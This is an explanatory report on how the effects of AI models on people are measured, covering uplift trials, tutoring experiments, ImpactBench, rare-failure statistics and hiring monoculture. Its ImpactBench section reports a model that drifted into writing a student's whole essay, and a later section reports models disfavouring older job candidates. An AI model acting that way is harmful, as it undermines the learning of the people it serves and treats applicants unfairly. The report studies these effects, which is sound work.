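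Each model went through each case twice, once without added instructions and once with a short instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice, correct unsafe plans, recommend the right level of care and write a summary that the patient could read to a clinician. Without the instruction, 9 of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. With it, none did, and the number of conversations containing a summary rose from 0 to 10 out of 12.

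The instruction was better at changing the order of the conversation than at getting the models to ask the decisive question. In the vomiting case, none of the three models initially asked about chronic illness or regular medicines, and only one did with the instruction. The scoring also matched the instruction's four steps, so some of the improvement shows only that the models followed the instruction. Early advice is not always dangerous, and even without the instruction, the models corrected 8 of 9 unsafe plans once the patient had stated them.

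Hua and colleagues also cite an evaluation of ChatGPT Health. In more than half of the emergencies, the product told patients to seek care within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. So newer models still have problems with medical conversations, but neither result is an uplift estimate. Hua and colleagues used scripts and a simulated patient, and they note that studies with real patients' messages remain less common.

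Simulated patients are still used to test medical tools. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a November evaluation of emergency triage tools, used GPT-5.2 to run one of the tools, play its patients and judge the results. Human evaluators also rated 40 cases, which is a useful check on the judge. But the patients in those cases were simulated too, so the ratings can't show what real patients would have left out. How much 2026 models help people diagnose themselves is therefore uncertain. There is more recent evidence for software and education.

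### Experienced software developers

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers who had worked on large public software projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs. For almost every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI, so each developer worked both with and without it. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

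The outcome was the percentage change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Developers took an estimated 19 percent longer with AI, after adjusting for task difficulty. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would therefore take 119 minutes with it. The developers had predicted 76 minutes, and after the trial they still believed that AI had cut the time to 80. Outside experts in economics predicted 61 minutes, and those in machine learning predicted 62. This is a good reason to measure uplift instead of asking users about it.

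Benchmark scores probably overstated how much the models helped in this setting. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution for several of the projects. But it typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that only checks whether the code runs would miss that remaining work. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

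Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from these developers to others, because people who know a project well have less to gain. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which productivity rose by 26 percent on average. Junior developers accounted for most of the gain, and senior developers who knew their code got little or none. The two trials therefore conflict less than their headline numbers do. Becker and colleagues also point out that earlier field experiments often counted lines of code or finished tasks, both of which can rise without more work getting done if AI writes wordier code or people split tasks up.

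METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), published that February, describes the trial of 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and explains why the researchers didn't trust the result. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18 percent for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 new developers, it estimated a cut of 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

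Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which skewed the trial. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks and AI halves the time for only five of them. The true saving is 25 percent, but if the developer holds back those five, the trial will measure no saving. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse.

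A study can give every participant AI and compare models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reported a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that people can get more done when models improve. But the pilot covered only one task, and because every participant had AI, it does not show how much faster either group was than people without it.

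A realistic test of models working alone also can't measure what people achieve with them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Such a model could still save an employee half the day, in which case the task score would understate uplift.

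When individuals work faster, their company may not speed up by as much. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the amount of software produced did not rise as much. With AI agents, the bottleneck was colleagues' review of new code, which took longer and led to more revisions. A trial that timed only the coding would not measure this extra review work.

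### Practice scores and exam scores

In education, how well students perform with the model can differ completely from how much they learn. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in high-school mathematics with about 1,000 students in three groups. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*, one group practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which included teachers' input and gave hints instead of direct answers. The control group had only its textbook and notes. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

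The GPT Base group scored 48 percent higher than the control group in practice and 17 percent lower on the exam. The GPT Tutor group scored 127 percent higher than the control group in practice and about the same as it on the exam. If the control group had averaged 40 points out of 100 on both the practice and the exam, GPT Base students would have scored 59 in practice and 33 on the exam, and GPT Tutor students 91 and about 40.

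According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most GPT Base students just asked for the answer, which the model got right only 51 percent of the time. A more accurate model would presumably have raised their practice scores, but it wouldn't have made them do more of the thinking. Both products ran on GPT-4, so a benchmark score for that model could not have shown that only one of them would harm exam results.

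GPT Tutor's result is easy to overstate because, as *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out, avoiding harm is not the same as producing a learning gain. The paper also describes a university physics trial in which a carefully designed AI tutor did produce larger immediate gains than active-learning classes.

More recent experiments are also more favourable to AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without ordinary AI tools. Students with access to AI scored higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. Students with AI also spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger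 share reading and searching for information, which may partly explain their higher scores.

*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, meaning that the difference was small enough for the researchers to treat as negligible. This is strong evidence that AI tutors can teach students who make an effort, but weaker evidence about other students, because the researchers excluded sessions with signs of low effort, very quick answers or frequent switching to other browser tabs. The results might therefore leave out students who only want the answer, like many in the GPT Base group.

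Newer models may have contributed to these better results, but the experiments also differ from the maths trial in their students, subjects and length. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a statistical review of many studies, found no significant difference in learning between versions of the models, even though GPT-4 scores higher than GPT-3.5 on reasoning benchmarks. The review may have lacked the data to detect a difference, but its result suggests that how a student uses the model can matter more than a modest improvement in the model's score.

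### ImpactBench and the limits of simulated users

A developer who can't run a trial for every new model might instead test for behaviour that earlier trials have linked to harm or benefit. ImpactBench, released in October 2026, takes this approach. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes 809 measures of behaviour, 460 of them desirable and 349 undesirable. For example, encouraging a student to attempt the next step is desirable, and doing the student's work is undesirable.

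Each of the 809 measures has three situations, and each situation has a teenage and an adult version. Testing ten models on all of them produces 48,540 conversations. One model plays the user, who has a stated goal and a hidden one that puts pressure on the model under test. The simulated user responds freely except at fixed moments, when it raises certain points so that every model faces the same critical turns. Another model reads the whole conversation and judges whether the behaviour occurred.

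*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports that the models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7 percent of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1 percent. Learning and skill development scored lowest of any topic, at 45.9 percent for showing desirable behaviour and 16.3 percent for avoiding undesirable behaviour. In one conversation, a model began by asking for a student's own ideas but ended up supplying a thesis, an outline and a complete essay, a change that a test of single replies would have missed.

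The benchmark can therefore test how models behave over a long conversation before release, with the same pressure on each model. Its automatic judge is reasonably reliable. It matched the majority view of an outside expert panel in 83.3 percent of cases, although the experts often disagreed with one another.

However, MIT Media Lab says that the scores don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use or how it affects users. The 16.3 percent score for learning, for example, doesn't mean that ordinary students get harmful help five times out of six. Experts judged that 70.9 percent of a sample of the conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model, which is probably much more than a typical user applies.

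Experts also rated 81.4 percent of the sampled conversations as realistic, but a conversation can look realistic without predicting what people will do. Simulated patients would have predicted the medical trial's results poorly even if each conversation had seemed natural, because they succeeded too often and varied too little. ImpactBench's simulated users might have the same weakness, and they can't take an exam a week later or decide whether to see a doctor.

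MIT Media Lab calls linking ImpactBench scores to real outcomes an essential next step. One way to start would be to run the benchmark on products already tested in a trial. If GPT Tutor scored much better than GPT Base on its learning measures, that would be some evidence that the measures can identify products that harm learning. If the two scored alike, developers would have little reason to rely on those measures when choosing a tutor for a school.

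## Effects that appear only across many users

A trial of a tutor or a medical chatbot measures what happens to individual people and averages the results. Some effects can't appear in that average because they are properties of a population. Diversity, for example, is how much stories differ from one another, so it can't be judged from a single story. One rejection letter doesn't show whether nine other employers will interview the applicant or reject them for the same reason. Similarly, one dangerous answer doesn't show how many others like it the model gave that day.

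### Rare failures in a billion conversations

Suppose a developer tests a model in 1,000 conversations and finds no dangerous answers. The failure rate isn't necessarily zero, but the clean result does put a limit on it. If the model fails with probability p in each conversation, independently of the others, the chance of n conversations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

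(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". For 1,000 clean conversations, the upper limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3 percent.

If people have a billion conversations a day with the model, a failure rate of 0.3 percent would mean 3 million failures a day. The real rate may be much lower, but even one failure in 100,000 conversations would mean 10,000 a day. A model that fails this rarely will pass a 1,000-conversation test 99 percent of the time. To bring the upper limit on the rate down to one in 100,000, the developer would need 300,000 conversations without a failure. If the next version halved a rate of one in 100,000, there would be 5,000 fewer failures a day, but the 1,000-conversation test would almost certainly show no difference.

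The rule also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones, which they rarely are. Good results on a thousand short, clear questions are weak evidence of how a model handles long conversations with someone in distress. A developer who focuses on difficult conversations will find more failures, but the failure rate will no longer describe ordinary use.

When a model has hundreds of millions of users, a small percentage of them is a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate implies about 1.2 million people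 a week. OpenAI also estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people, some of whom are also in the first group.

Messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent are easy to miss in a sample. They make up about 0.05 percent of messages, so 1,000 messages picked at random would include none about 61 percent of the time. Users who show these signs are also hard to count automatically. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of the users who show explicit signs and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would flag 135 of the 150 who show signs, but also nearly 1,000 who don't. A developer who counted every flagged user would get a total more than seven times too high. OpenAI warns about this effect and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

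The 1.2 million figure counts people who may need help, not failures by the model, and it doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Estimating failures would also require knowing how often the model responds badly in such conversations. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for the previous version. The remaining 9 percent can't be applied to the 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, and it says the error rates don't represent average use. OpenAI estimates that bad responses of this kind fell by 65 percent in actual use, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. Even that rate would describe only the model's replies, and the clinicians who judged such replies agreed with one another just 71 to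 77 percent of the time.

### The same mistake at every employer

It matters both how many failures occur and whether they keep happening to the same people. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of good applicants, and every good applicant applies to all ten. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use one model in the same way, they reject the same people, so one good applicant in ten is rejected by every employer.

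| | Independent mistakes | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Each employer's accuracy on good applicants | 90% | 90% |
| Average wrongful rejections per good applicant | 1 | 1 |
| Good applicants whom all ten accept | 35% | 90% |
| Good applicants whom all ten reject | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |

An auditor who tested each employer's system separately would find 90 percent accuracy in both columns. Sharing a model keeps the number of wrongful rejections the same but concentrates them on a tenth of the good applicants, while the other nine-tenths do better than they would with separate models. This is an example of monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that make similar errors. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop.

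Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned this comparison into a measure. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share that independent errors would produce:

H = observed share failed by everyone / (failure rate 1 × failure rate 2 × … × failure rate k)

A value of 1 means that the systems fail the same people no more often than chance would predict. In the example with one shared model, H is 0.1 / 0.1¹⁰, or one billion. Real values are much lower, partly because human employers don't make independent mistakes either. As Bommasani and colleagues note, hiring managers may want the same things and share the same prejudices. But those prejudices also vary between firms. In one study they cite, 21 percent of firms accounted for 46 percent of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant could still find a fairer employer.

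Experiments have tested whether systems built from shared parts fail the same people more often. Sharing training data reliably had this effect. Building several systems on one general-purpose model had it only in some cases, depending on how developers adapted the model to each job. Knowing that employers buy from a common supplier is therefore not enough to tell how alike their decisions will be, and someone has to measure it.

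In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. On a second leaderboard, whose questions had more options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more, but more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link.

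Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since many models, and presumably many people, will choose a wrong answer that is nearly right. Comparing the agreement with random guessing therefore overstates how much of it comes from the models themselves. Agreement on wrong answers is also an imperfect measure for hiring, because the only possible mistake about a good applicant is to reject them, so any two models that are both wrong about that applicant must agree.

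Kim and colleagues had 20 models score 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of the same pool. If 20 employers chose independently at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. If all 20 had used the same model for the same job, the share would have been 75 percent. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview than using a single model, but still far more than independent random choices would. Some of the 20 percent were surely poor candidates whom any sensible employer would turn down, and the simulation doesn't separate them from good candidates who were unlucky.

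Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tried to separate agreement about merit from shared prejudice. They tested base and post-trained versions of ten open models from different companies. A base model has only learned to predict text, while a post-trained model has been trained further to work as an assistant. For each of 76 occupations, the models chose between pairs of artificial candidates whose skills, degrees and job histories followed real labour-market data. The researchers then changed one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, gender or age, and left everything else the same.

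A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the rival. Ten independent coin flips would produce this result about 1 percent of the time. The exclusion rate was 5.6 percent for base models and 17.3 percent for post-trained models. Most of the increase probably came from better judgement, since ten competent recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak candidate. After post-training, the candidates' qualifications explained 16.5 percent of the variation in the models' choices, up from 9.3 percent, while race, gender and age explained only about 1.6 percent.

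The differences between groups are more troubling because the candidates' qualifications were identical. Among post-trained models, exclusion rates ranged from 12.2 percent for the least affected demographic group to 21.7 percent for the most affected. The average rate was 20.1 percent for older candidates and 14.5 percent for younger ones. Post-training shifted eight of the ten models against older candidates, so an older applicant couldn't reliably avoid the problem by applying to an employer that used a different model. The models were small enough to run on one chip and were given short profiles instead of full résumés, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial hiring tools. But Bone and colleagues could find the pattern only by testing the ten models on the same candidates and comparing the answers.

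### Whether monoculture leaves more people without jobs

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture won't leave more people unemployed, despite these exclusion rates, because the number of jobs doesn't depend on how employers rank applicants. Suppose 100 people apply for 90 jobs and all the employers use the same ranking. The first employer hires the top candidate, the second hires the next one, and so on until the jobs run out, leaving ten people without work. If every employer used a different ranking, ten people would still be left without work, though probably not the same ten.

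This is a strong reply to the ten-employer example, which doesn't specify how many people each employer needs. For independent mistakes to leave almost every good applicant with a job, the employers would have to create extra jobs. The same reply applies to the 20 percent in the résumé simulation, since interviews aren't jobs. When Kim and colleagues ran a second simulation with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, a single shared model helped applicants in some ways. Those who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, because an applicant whom one employer liked had offers from all of them. People who could send out many applications also had less of an edge. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job when all the firms used one model, but about seven times as likely when the firms ranked people at random.

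Critics of monoculture can argue that an interview has value in itself, as practice or as a fair hearing. Hedden and Raghavan accept that it sometimes does, but doubt that this matters much to someone who doesn't get the job. They also consider whether monoculture would shut out the same people year after year. They reply that a ranking that reflects new qualifications and recent work would change over time, and that a set of different rankings can also keep leaving out the same person.

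On discrimination, they show that whether several algorithms are better than one depends on the biases of those available. If each algorithm is biased against a different group, using several protects people. If none is extremely biased, one shared algorithm can be safer, and it is easier to inspect. The results of Bone and colleagues suggest that most of the available models may lean the same way. In that case, neither a single model nor a mixture protects older applicants, and because the number of jobs is fixed, the jobs they lose go to younger applicants.

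The fixed-jobs argument also doesn't extend to every use of a model. The number of correct diagnoses, for example, isn't fixed. If two medical tools each miss 10 percent of cases of a disease and their errors are independent, a patient with the disease who consults both has a 1 percent chance that both miss it. If the tools miss the same cases, the chance is 10 percent, and the second opinion adds nothing. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. Correlated errors seem more worrying in those fields than in hiring, where most of the research has been done.

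### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Monoculture can also hurt employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this in a model of two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rely on its own recruiter or on an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the recruiters make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

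To see how this can go wrong, suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary, and both firms want the outstanding one. A recruiter ranks that candidate first 60 percent of the time, second 25 percent and last 15 percent. The algorithm is slightly better, at 65, 22 and 13 percent.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on one list and get the outstanding candidate 65 + 22 = 87 percent of the time. If both use recruiters, the first firm hires the outstanding candidate 60 percent of the time. When it hires an ordinary candidate instead, the second firm's recruiter picks the outstanding candidate over the remaining one 72.5 percent of the time. This is the 60 percent of cases in which the second recruiter ranked the outstanding candidate first, plus half of the 25 percent in which one ordinary candidate ranked higher, because half the time the first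 firm has already hired that person. Together the two firms succeed 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.725 = 89 percent of the time. The recruiters are less accurate individually but do better as a pair because the second can correct the first one's mistake.

| Who uses the algorithm | Chance for a firm with the algorithm | Chance for a firm with a recruiter | Chance that either firm succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | – | 44.5% | 89.0% |
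| One firm | 47.7% | 42.7% | 90.4% |
| Both firms | 43.5% | – | 87.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. Switching from a recruiter to the algorithm raises a firm's chance from 44.5 to 47.7 percent if its rival uses a recruiter, and from 42.7 to 43.5 percent if its rival uses the algorithm. So both firms switch, and both end up at 43.5 percent, lower than the 44.5 percent they had when both used recruiters.

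Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though they would hire better people if neither used it. The proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings of equal accuracy disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm ahead of it has a less accurate ranking. The result doesn't require a sudden change in the economy or a biased or badly made algorithm. A test of the algorithm alone would correctly show that it is more accurate than a recruiter.

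The theorem shows that such a loss is possible, but not how large it is. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) extended the model to any number of firms and sources of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 model.) They found that when every firm chooses what is best for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable total, provided that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. They describe this as reassuring. Losing half the value would still be very bad, but that is the worst case, and the loss in the three-candidate example is only a few percent.

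Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market using real résumés, and their results also suggest that accuracy can matter more than independent errors. Firms in the simulation hired the best people when they used the latest models, even though those models made more similar errors than randomly chosen ones did.

Hedden and Raghavan take the employers' problem more seriously than the worry about exclusion, since many independent judgements contain more information than one. They think the best version of the objection is about learning. If a shared system initially underrates some kind of candidate, nobody hires such people, so nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. In their simulations of repeated hiring, firms with separate initial information made better choices over time than firms that all started with the same limited information.

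But firms did even better when one system combined everything the separate firms knew. Monoculture therefore does harm in these models because it loses information, and a shared system that kept the information would avoid that harm. Hedden and Raghavan admit that competing companies might never pool their data. Using separate systems also has less of an advantage if their errors are already correlated, as Kim and colleagues found.

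### Better stories that are more alike

Using AI for creative work may reduce variety. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, some writers received story ideas from a language model. According to *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026), the ideas made individual stories more novel and useful, especially those by the least creative writers, but the stories written with AI were more alike. Someone grading the stories one by one would have seen the improvement but not the loss of variety.

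A simple measure of diversity is the chance that two randomly picked stories have different plots. If ten plots are equally common, that chance is 90 percent. If 70 percent of writers use the same plot and the rest divide evenly among ten others, it falls to about 50 percent, even though there are now eleven plots. Instead of comparing plots, researchers usually compute a score for how much two texts differ in meaning and average it over all pairs.

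Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, used such an average to work out what happens as more people adopt the same AI. If a share x of people use it, the diversity of everyone's work together is:

D(x) = (1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)B

H is the average difference between two texts by people working alone, A is the average difference between two texts made with AI, and B is the average difference between one text of each kind. Each weight is the probability of drawing that kind of pair.

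The formula implies that early evidence can be misleading. Suppose H and B are both 0.8 and A is 0.4. When the first fifth of people adopt the AI, diversity falls only from 0.80 to 0.78. When the last fifth adopt it, diversity falls from 0.54 to 0.40. If AI texts differ more from human ones, with B at 0.9, the first fifth of adopters raise diversity to 0.82 because a few AI texts add variety, but it still falls to 0.40 once everyone uses the AI. A study of a new tool's early users could therefore find no loss of diversity, or even a gain, and a large loss could still follow.

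To get values for the formula, Nguyen and colleagues collected short stories and creative scientific hypotheses, 50 for each combination of task and way of working. One task asked why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People working alone suggested that an artist was erasing the stars from an illusion, a huge cloud was passing in front of them, or aliens were draining their energy. Three answers from the AI all involved dark matter, which was a drifting sheet in one, a sheet of living organisms in another and a living wave in the third.

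As the share of AI users rose, average quality improved and diversity generally fell. Diversity fell most when people copied the AI's text. It fell less when the AI wrote a draft and a person finished it, or the reverse, but was still lower than when people worked alone. The best results came when the AI supplied only ideas and people did the writing. At full adoption, this produced more diverse hypotheses than people produced alone, and only slightly less diverse stories. This is a little surprising, because an earlier review that Boussioux and colleagues cite concluded that AI reduces variety most at the ideas stage. The study designs differ, and the evidence doesn't yet settle which stage matters most.

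Using five models and a range of invented personalities, instead of a single model, also preserved more diversity in most cases. The study's main weakness is that nobody in it chose whether to adopt AI. The researchers created each adoption rate by mixing texts from separate groups, and real adopters might differ from everyone else in ways that change the result.

Two randomised trials from April 2026 had more encouraging results (Jo and Raghavan, *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*). In one, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 people wrote sales pitches for a camera. Half of each group could use an AI assistant freely, and half wrote alone. Most of the AI users asked for at least one complete draft. Those first drafts were 43 percent more similar to one another, on measures of meaning and style, than the same people's final texts. Editing and further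 requests recovered "much (but not all)" of the lost diversity. In 19 of 28 comparisons, the AI users' final texts were still significantly more alike than those of people who wrote alone.

These results suggest that experiments in which people take the AI's first suggestion exaggerate the loss of variety. They are weaker evidence that longer conversations with an AI restore it, because Jo and Raghavan didn't randomise how long people worked. The people who kept revising may have cared more about being original. Much of the recovery also seems to have come from people's own editing. In the story trial, AI users offered a reward for originality spent up to 50 percent more time writing requests to the AI than those offered one for technical quality, but diversity didn't increase to match.

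The reward, which the researchers did randomise, made AI users' camera pitches clearly more diverse, but its effect on the stories was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants with more AI experience kept more of the AI's wording, so the recovery in diversity might shrink as people get used to these tools.

Rewarding originality may also fail if people can't tell what everyone else is making. Boussioux and colleagues studied 73 websites that graduate students built with one AI tool, each for a different real business. The students knew that original design would earn marks, yet 88 percent of the sites fell into six visual styles. Students' satisfaction with their sites had no detectable relationship to how unusual the sites were. The study had no comparison group building websites without AI, and web design was already becoming more uniform before these tools existed, so the results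 can't show how much of the similarity the AI caused.

Whether less variety is bad depends on the task. Patients who ask about the safe dose of the same medicine should all get the same answer, but if a thousand novelists or research teams have the same idea, most of their effort is wasted.

### What developers could estimate before release

Correlated error is the easiest of these effects to estimate in advance, because evaluators already collect most of the necessary data. Many models are tested on the same benchmark questions, so anyone who has the individual answers can calculate how often two models fail together. Kim and colleagues recommend tracking this continuously on leaderboards. Average scores don't reveal it, since two models that each score 90 percent might share all of their errors or none. The test also has to resemble the intended use, so a company selling a hiring tool should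 compare models on job applications rather than general-knowledge questions. Even then, the test can't show how many employers will use each model or how they will combine its ranking with human judgement.

A developer can also measure how much a model's outputs resemble one another by giving it the same creative task many times. Nguyen and colleagues tried to predict the diversity of work that people would make with an AI before collecting any of it. Predictions based only on the adoption rate had a typical error of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error fell to 0.016 when the predictions also used the variety of the AI's own outputs, their distance from human texts, and how strongly a similar tool had influenced its users. The predictions covered new combinations of model and way of working, but only for tasks already in the study, so their accuracy on other kinds of creative work is unknown.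 Developers would also have to guess the adoption rate, although they could plot the predicted diversity for every rate from 0 to 100 percent.

Testing before release can only partly predict how many people a model's failures will affect. With automated tests, a developer can run 300,000 conversations and put a fairly tight limit on the failure rate for a particular kind of conversation. But the number of people who will have that kind of conversation depends on who uses the product and what they use it for. OpenAI combines difficult tests before release with estimates from real use, and a company that already has millions of users can base its forecast for the next model on how people use the current one. For a new product, or a use that nobody anticipated, developers don't have this data until people have started relying on the model.

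## How effects on society are measured

Once people use a model widely, researchers can look for its effects in company logs, surveys, government records, experiments and reports of harm. Each of these measures something narrower than the model's effect on society. Most also don't show what would have happened without the model, so researchers have to estimate that separately.

| Instrument | What it counts | Counterfactual | Typical delay | How it misleads |
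|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Conversations with one company's product, or its users | None | Days | Logs record what people asked, not what they did next |
| Adoption surveys | People or firms that report using AI | None | Weeks to months | "Use" can mean once a year or all day |
| Official statistics | Jobs, wages, deaths, crimes | None until a researcher supplies one | Months to years | Records rarely show who used AI |
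| Field experiments | Outcomes for people assigned at random | The control group | Months | Effects on people outside the experiment go unseen |
| Before-and-after comparisons with a control group | Users' change minus non-users' change | The non-users' change | Months to years | The groups may already have been drifting apart |
| Incident reports | Harmful events that someone noticed and reported | None | Days to months | Counts also change when reporting habits do |

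### Logs, surveys and official records

Usage logs provide data quickly, but the measured share of political use depends heavily on how the analyst defines the categories. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) cite figures for US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. Conversations touching on politics, public policy or social issues made up 5.75 percent. Data from the same week can therefore be used to argue that political use is rare or that it is common enough to worry about.

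Adoption surveys have a similar problem, because the share of firms that use AI can be far from the share of workers who use it. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, and the share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. If 25 firms with 200 employees each use AI and 75 firms with 10 employees each do not, the firms that use AI employ 87 percent of the workers, but many of those workers may rarely use it. In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily.

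One country's figures are also a poor guide to another's. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues report that AI adoption is above 50 percent of the population in some countries and probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Official statistics cover nearly everyone and go back to before chatbots existed, so they are the best source for studying slow changes. But a payroll record lists a worker's employer and wage, and usually not whether AI did part of the job. Researchers therefore sort occupations by how exposed to AI they seem to be, and sorting errors make effects look smaller. Suppose AI cuts employment by 10 percent in exposed occupations and has no effect elsewhere. If the two groups are the same size and a fifth of each is misclassified, the data will show employment falling by 8 percent in the group labeled exposed and 2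 percent in the other, an apparent effect of 6 percentage points instead of 10.

Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody had thought to measure, but they are poor evidence of how common those harms are. Bengio and colleagues consider AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail well documented, but found little systematic data on how often these happen or how severe they are.

### A worked difference-in-differences example

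Researchers often can't assign AI at random to whole firms or regions. They can instead use difference-in-differences, a method that compares how adopters and non-adopters changed over the same period. For example, a hypothetical study could compare changes at accounting firms that adopted an AI tool in 2025 with changes at those that did not.

| Average number of junior staff | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
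|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopted AI | 50 | 44 | −6 |
| Firms that did not | 40 | 38 | −2 |

Someone who looked only at 2026 would conclude that firms with AI employ six more juniors. Someone who looked only at the adopters would conclude that AI cost each of them six. Difference-in-differences subtracts the other firms' change:

effect = (44 − 50) − (38 − 40) = −4

This removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as the adopters' larger size, and any shock that affected both equally, such as a weak economy. The resulting estimate is that AI left each adopter with four fewer junior jobs.

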